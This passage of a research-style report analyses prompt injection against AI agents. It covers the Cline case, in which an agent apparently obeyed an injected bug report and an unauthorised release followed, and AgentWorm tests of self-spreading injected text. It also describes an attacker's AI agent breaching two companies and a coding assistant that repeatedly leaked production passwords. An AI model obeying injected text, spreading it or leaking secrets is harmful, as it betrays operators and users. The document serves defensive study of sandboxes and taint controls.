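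The public evidence that Claude obeyed the injection is strong but indirect. Rizwan explains that an attacker "could" have tricked the agent this way, but never states that one did. Bargury recovered the deleted bug report from a public archive of GitHub activity, but not the software it led to. The exposed token makes it very likely that someone exploited the flaw. That person may not have been the user from 28 January, because others could see Khan's tests until about the time Cline removed the agent. Bargury thinks the culprit was a bug hunter proving a point, because the same account had probed a test project that New Relic, another software company, had set up for bug hunters.

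The effect reached a second system. An injection in the agent led to an unauthorised release, even though the agent could read Cline's code but not change it. But only one model had to follow the attacker's text. The attacker then relied on ordinary software and a stolen credential, and the release process would have been just as exposed without any AI in it. Neither this case nor any of the web and scam reports confirms a loss caused by one AI system passing an injection to another.

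### Incidents without an injection

Two incidents reported later in 2026 could easily end up in a count of injections, but neither involved one.

Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an attacker's AI agent that probed the systems of Perplexity, an AI search company, for about two weeks from late October. The agent failed there but got into two other companies. At one, it found a working credential in the history of some old code. At the other, it logged in to an exposed management system. The AI was the attacker in this case, and it used the kinds of openings that human attackers have used for years.

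The other incident, described in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, had no attacker. A company's coding assistant needed one access token, and the project's instructions pointed it to a file that also held production passwords. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. If investigators had seen only the passwords leaving the company, they might well have suspected an injection.

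### Where each report falls

The table sorts the main reports by what they establish. "Not shown" means that the report gives no evidence either way.

| Report | Planted | Read | Obeyed | Reached a second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, web search | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Sewani, ten pages | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Unit 42, twelve cases | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
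| Microsoft, memory links | Yes | Only in an illustration | Only in an illustration | Not shown |
| Zscaler, payment scam | Yes | Only in a sandbox | By 4 of 26 models, in a sandbox | Not shown |
| Proofpoint, tools for sale | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cline | Yes | Very probably | Very probably | Yes, through ordinary software |

### Why the evidence is so thin

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. Sewani's article ends with what Forcepoint blocks for its customers, and Unit 42's lists four Palo Alto products. That is no reason to think the companies invented the pages, but it probably affects how they describe them, such as by calling a request for a poem a denial-of-service attack.

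Google and Microsoft have a different conflict of interest, because they sell AI assistants as well as security. They are in a better position than almost anyone to measure how often planted text reaches those assistants and how often it works, but neither company's report includes these numbers.

Victims have reasons to keep quiet, and many won't know they were attacked. Cline left Khan's warning unanswered for 39 days and acted when he made it public. The later attack was hard to hide because the altered package was in a public store. If an assistant had instead sent one private file to a stranger, the public would probably never have heard of it. A person who buys the wrong product because of a poisoned recommendation has even less evidence of an attack.

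Even if nobody has publicly confirmed a loss from an injection passing between AI systems, many such losses could have occurred. Suppose that one successful injection in a hundred ever becomes public, and that cases come to light independently. If N injections have succeeded, the chance of hearing about none is 0.99 to the power N, which stays above 5% until N reaches about 300. On these assumptions, there could have been anywhere from none to a few hundred. The one-in-a-hundred figure is made up, and nobody has the data to replace it with a real one.

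Logs often can't show whether a prompt injection caused an agent's action. A typical log might record that an agent sent an email, but not which passage in its context led it to do so. An investigator would need the full context, which the operator may not have kept. Running the agent again might give a different result, and the agent's own explanation may be unreliable because it is just more output from the same model.

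Investigators of the Cline and Perplexity attacks were lucky to find the evidence they did. Bargury could recover a deleted bug report because GitHub activity is public, and Perplexity learned how its attacker worked because the attacker had left thousands of files exposed on a server. An injection that travelled through private email or a company's chat channels would rarely leave such evidence.

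The web searches are also better at finding clumsy attacks. Google and Forcepoint both started from well-known phrases, which pranksters and beginners copy from one another. Such a search would have missed the EchoLeak email, which contained no such phrases. The searches therefore pick up many jokes and probably miss the most careful attacks, and it isn't possible to correct for one error without knowing the size of the other.

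Better numbers would have to come from the companies that run the assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish how often test attacks succeed against their models. They could also report how often their deployed products encounter planted text and how often the products act on it.

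## Do systems secured one by one stay secure when connected?

Suppose a company has measured how often an injection gets past each of its AI systems and wants to know how safe they are when connected. Two simple calculations lead to opposite conclusions.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an attacker who combined several known techniques succeeded 1% of the time in Anthropic's tests. If the company's systems read 100 hostile texts, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

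1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

When an injection has to pass from one system to the next, more steps make it less likely to succeed. AgentWorm's direct messages succeeded in about 74% of hops, so the chance of getting through three hops in a row is

0.74³ ≈ 41%

The exposure calculation applies when the attacker needs only one success, for example when the same email reaches a hundred assistants and any of them could leak the file. The chain calculation applies when every system on the path must fail for the attack to succeed. One well-protected system stops a chain that must pass through it, but it does not protect the other 99 assistants that received the email.

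Real networks usually offer an attacker several chains at once. With m separate chains of h hops, each hop succeeding with probability p, the chance that at least one chain gets through is 1 − (1 − pʰ)ᵐ. At 74% per hop, ten three-hop chains would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. At 1% per hop, a single three-hop chain would succeed about once in a million tries. Better models therefore help much more against chains than against single exposures. Reducing the rate from 1% to 0.2% makes an attack 5 times less likely to succeed through one exposure and 125 times less likely through a three-hop chain.

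### Why independence is doubtful

Repeated attacks on the same system are not independent. The next table compares reported success rates with the rates we would expect from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent. The Claude figures are Gray Swan results that Schneier on Security and The Decoder reported, and the other two come from the worm tests by Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted | Reported |
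|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 3 | 95% | 84% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 3 | 86% | 56% |

Every reported rate is below the prediction, as we would expect if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The worm figures exaggerate this gap because AgentWorm retried only when the target had not stored the text, not when a trial failed at a later step.

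Dependence between attempts can make an injection less likely to succeed across many exposures but more likely to get through a chain. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a text works either on every copy of a model or on none. A hundred exposures to one text would then produce at least one success 1% of the time instead of 63%, and the three-hop chain would succeed 74% of the time instead of 41%. Many agents run on the same few models, so an injection that has passed one hop may have a better than average chance at the next.

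Rewording has the opposite effect, since it can weaken the text as agents pass it on. If every hop had a 74% chance of success, chains limited to five hops would average about 2.2 hops. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 3.0 for direct messages. Either the early hops succeeded more often than the later ones, or the average includes the agent that the researchers infected themselves. If the early hops did succeed more often, 41% is probably too low for the first three.

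Two links in a chain may have very different attack success rates even if they use the same model, as VentureBeat's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings showed.

### Forbidding a sequence of events

Zha and Wang propose a defence that doesn't depend on estimating such rates. They call it RTW-A, and it is meant to make the following sequence impossible, whatever the model decides:

1. **Tainted write:** an agent saves content to a persistent carrier, f, and the content comes from an attacker, from outside, or from a model that has read untrusted text.
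2. **Exposed read:** the content of f later enters a model's context or another component that decides what the agent does.
3. **High-risk action:** the agent does something that could preserve or spread the influence, such as changing its memory, messaging another agent or running a command.

If W, R and A stand for these steps and ≺ means "comes before", the forbidden sequence is W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A. The steps can be days apart, and the agent may have permission for each of them. Ordinary permissions are therefore a clumsy defence. Zha and Wang tried them on one framework and had to switch off both file writing and messaging to prevent storage and spread, which also stopped the agent from doing its job.

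They argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems. In conventional security, reading a file mainly threatens its secrecy, but when a model reads a file, the contents can change the model's next decision. RTW-A therefore separates exposed reads from "opaque" reads, in which ordinary software examines the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code. Opaque reads remain available even for tainted files.

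The defence has four mechanisms, all of which run outside the model:

- **Re-entry control:** the software refuses to load a tainted file into the context of a model that can still take high-risk actions.
- **Sealed settings:** the agent cannot change the files that define its identity and core rules. An administrator has to update them through a separate process.
- **Typed memory:** anything the agent wants to remember goes into a holding area that no session loads automatically. Software moves an item into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format and meets limits on its source, scope, authority and lifetime.
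- **Reduced powers:** after a model reads untrusted outside text, the software marks it as contaminated. The model can still summarise and classify, but high-risk actions are blocked or need approval.

Suppose a worm's message arrives in a chat channel. The agent has to read it, so the software withdraws the model's riskier powers. The agent then cannot repeat the message to other agents or save it where a scheduled check will load it. It can still save the text in an ordinary file, but the software marks the file as tainted and won't later load it into a model with full powers.

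According to Zha and Wang's theorem, no attacker-controlled content can complete the forbidden sequence under these rules, however many agents or carriers are involved. The proof has two cases. If the content returns from a file, an earlier tainted write must have put it there, so re-entry control blocks the read. If it arrives from outside for the first time, there is no earlier write to detect, but the reduced powers block the action that would follow.

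### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because its assumptions do most of the work:

- Every exposed read and high-risk action passes through the controlling software.
- Labels survive from one session to the next and stay with a file even if its name changes.
- The software can tell files that start out clean from files that came from outside.
- Everything a contaminated model writes counts as tainted, and the model cannot clear the label.

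A product whose central software controls all files and tools could meet these conditions. Zha and Wang say that if an agent can reach the disk directly, the operating system or a container would have to enforce the rules.

The proof also covers only the strict version, in which the software always denies high-risk actions to a contaminated model. The practical version lets a person approve an action or clear a label, so someone who approves the wrong message could complete the sequence. The guarantee covers actions, not the accuracy of what the model writes. A contaminated model is still allowed to write ordinary files, so an assistant could halve the figures in a report and a person could then send it to a customer.

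An agent running this defence doesn't need other systems to keep the labels. It treats messages from other agents as untrusted when it first reads them, whether or not the sender labelled them. It can therefore avoid acting on an injection or passing it on, even if every other system it talks to is unprotected. The theorem would cover the whole network only if every agent ran the defence.

Shared storage needs more care because an unprotected agent might write directly to a file that a protected agent treats as clean, leaving no record of the change. Either the storage system has to maintain the labels, or the protected agent has to treat the whole shared folder as outside content.

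Common provenance standards would still be useful to a protected agent, mainly because it could do more work safely, which is a somewhat different reason than their supporters usually give. Without labels from other products, the agent can stay safe by treating every sender as untrusted, but it will refuse many harmless requests. Reliable labels would let it identify which messages it could safely act on.

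Zha and Wang tried the defence on only one of their three frameworks. They report that it blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated while the agents carried on with normal work, but they don't give the number of trials, the share of ordinary tasks completed or the delay the checks caused.

The claim about normal work is also hard to reconcile with the rules. An agent in a group chat reads other people's messages all day, so it would be contaminated most of the time, and messaging other agents counts as a high-risk action. The agents in the test could send messages as part of "authorized operations", but it isn't clear how often someone had to authorise them.

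### A separate context for each app

Wang and colleagues describe a design for ChatGPT that borrows from operating systems. They haven't built it, but the hotel attack would go roughly like this:

1. The user asks for viewpoints near Tokyo. ChatGPT opens a fresh context for the attractions finder and gives it a summary of the request.
2. The app sends its false message about Osaka, which stays inside that context.
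3. The app returns its list of viewpoints. The model running the main conversation inspects the list before accepting it.
4. The user asks for hotels. ChatGPT opens another fresh context for the hotel app, with a summary that mentions Tokyo.

The attacker now has to get the false claim past the inspection in step 3. If the claim passes, the main model may write "Osaka" in its summary for the hotel app, and the hotel app's fresh context will be wrong from the start.

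Wang and colleagues argue that no inspection of ordinary language can be completely reliable, because the judging model has to read the attacker's text. For example, a list of hotels might include a remark about which city the user prefers for future searches. A filter strict enough to reject that remark would also reject honest explanations.

Wolf and colleagues proved that if a model has any chance of producing a certain behaviour, some prompt can elicit it. This means no one can guarantee that the model will never behave that way, but the proof doesn't show how hard such a prompt is to find. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, no known defence could reliably stop a model from writing the word "purple". Yet a simple program could enforce that rule perfectly by searching the model's output for the word, because the rule concerns the form of the text, which can be checked without understanding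 the meaning.

A platform can also check the form of an app's reply if it restricts the reply to fixed fields. A field with m permitted values can carry at most log₂ m bits. A yes or no carries at most one bit, a date in the next year about 8.5, and a hotel from an approved list of 1,000 about 10. None of these can hold a written instruction, but a 200-character description can.

Wang and colleagues accept that restricting the format would reduce the risk. They also suggest that apps declare the purpose of the data they share, such as a hotel list for display only. The declaration would be a firm limit if it fixed the format or kept the text away from the model. If a model had to decide whether the text matched its declared purpose, the attacker could try to influence that decision too.

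The assistant would be less useful. The hotel app could still show its descriptions in its own panel, where the user could read them without the model doing so. But the user couldn't ask ChatGPT which hotel sounds quietest or whether the reviews mention building work. Much of the help people want when planning a trip is answers to questions like these.

### Advice, restrictions and a sandbox

Zhang and colleagues tested defences against AgentWorm on four of their five models, leaving out Nemotron-3-Super. The worm had succeeded in 65% of trials on those four.

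The simplest defence was to add security advice to the agent's standing instructions. The researchers took three versions from advice that OpenClaw users had published, each of which added to the one before:

| Advice | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Be cautious, and ask before acting externally when in doubt | 55% |
| Treat outside content as data and not as instructions | 53% |
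| Refuse outside requests to change the agent's own settings | 37% |

The last version of the advice describes the attack almost exactly, but the worm still succeeded in more than a third of trials. In many of those cases, the model read the advice and the injected text from the same file, treated them as equally authoritative, and followed whichever gave more specific steps.

Oddly, attacks through extensions succeeded more often with the second version of the advice (75%) than with the first (65%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were responding to the text's framing. But each figure seems to rest on only 20 trials, so the difference is two successes and could easily be chance.

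OpenClaw also has built-in controls that work outside the model. An operator can restrict the agent to a short list of commands or disable commands altogether. Alternatively, the operator can run the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that discards its changes when the session ends. The results were very different:

| Control | Stored the text | Carried out the task | Passed the text on | All three |
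|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Command restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The command restrictions have a zero in the last column only because the researchers counted an attack as successful if it completed all three steps. Agents still stored and spread the text almost as often as before, because OpenClaw writes files through a separate tool. The zero for carrying out the task may also depend on how the researchers wrote the attack. They say one of the tasks, fetching new orders from the attacker, can work without running commands, but the version they tested used one.

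The sandbox stopped the attack on every model and by every route. A model could still change its settings, but only in a temporary copy. The researchers ran few trials for each combination, but this matters less than usual because the result follows from how the sandbox works. A flaw that let the agent write outside the sandbox would remove the protection.

The sandbox may allow some spread that this test did not measure. Zhang and colleagues checked whether an agent passed the text on in a new channel, after the sandbox had discarded it. When Zha and Wang disabled file writing, their agents could still forward text they had just received. A sandboxed agent that can send messages might do the same until its session ends. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how much the sandbox interferes with ordinary use, such as whether an agent can still save a preference its owner wants it to remember.

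### Controls that operators left off

To see whether people used these controls, Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub in April 2026 for public OpenClaw configuration files. They found 104 and could analyse 82. None enabled the sandbox, and only three files restricted commands. None of the 50 files from actual use (36 backups of people's settings and 14 active deployments) had either control.

Many of these operators had thought about security. In 29 of the 36 backups, anyone connecting to the agent had to authenticate first. Authentication keeps strangers from giving the agent instructions directly, but it doesn't stop an injection, which arrives in content the agent reads during an authorised session.

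Fifty files are a small sample of more than 40,000 active copies. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no sandbox would be compatible with about 7% of operators using one. These files aren't a random sample, and people who publish their settings may be less cautious than people who keep them private. Still, it would be surprising if most operators had the sandbox on.

Of 393 instruction templates in two community collections, 55% contained no security advice, and most of the rest gave advice on matters such as privacy. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that fewer than five templates told the agent to protect its own settings, and in another that none did.

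Operators seem to weaken security settings partly because the stricter ones are inconvenient. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then chose a weaker setting. Another user found that permanently approving one harmless command could let the agent run many others. Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw turn the sandbox on by default, so that operators would have to choose to turn it off.

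The survey complicates the case for securing each application. Even a control that works perfectly in a test doesn't protect operators who leave it off, and thousands of them are unlikely to turn it on individually. But OpenClaw's maintainers could turn it on by default for everyone without negotiating a standard with any other company.

### Protecting one system and protecting the rest

A company that isolates its agents properly can protect them from this kind of worm without waiting for anyone else. This also helps its neighbours a little, because the worm cannot spread through those agents. The outbreak model that Zhang and colleagues used can give a rough estimate of how many agents would need protection for an outbreak to die out.

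Let v be the share of agents with complete protection. Contacts with those agents always fail, so the outbreak grows only if

kp(1 − v) > g/(1 − g)

with k contacts per cycle, success chance p (now for unprotected agents only) and clean-up chance g, as before. With 5% clean-up, the smallest protected share that prevents growth is:

| Success per contact | At five contacts per cycle | At one contact per cycle |
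|---|---|---|
| 63% | 98% | 92% |
| 10% | 89% | 47% |
| 2% | 47% | 0% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |

These calculations have the same weaknesses as the original model, but they show how better models and better isolation can compensate for each other. With the models in AgentWorm's tests, nearly every agent would need a sandbox. If only 2% of contacts succeeded, protecting about half of the agents would be enough, even at the higher contact rate.

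For the model-first view, this means an imperfect model can still prevent a large outbreak, although a single attack could seriously harm its victim. Better models are also the main defence when the user wants the model to read free text, because neither a sandbox nor a fixed format can detect wrong figures in a report.

The results most strongly support securing each application, because a protected agent stays protected even when the agents connected to it are not. This works only when a system's owner controls the boundary, and the hotel app's developer does not control it.
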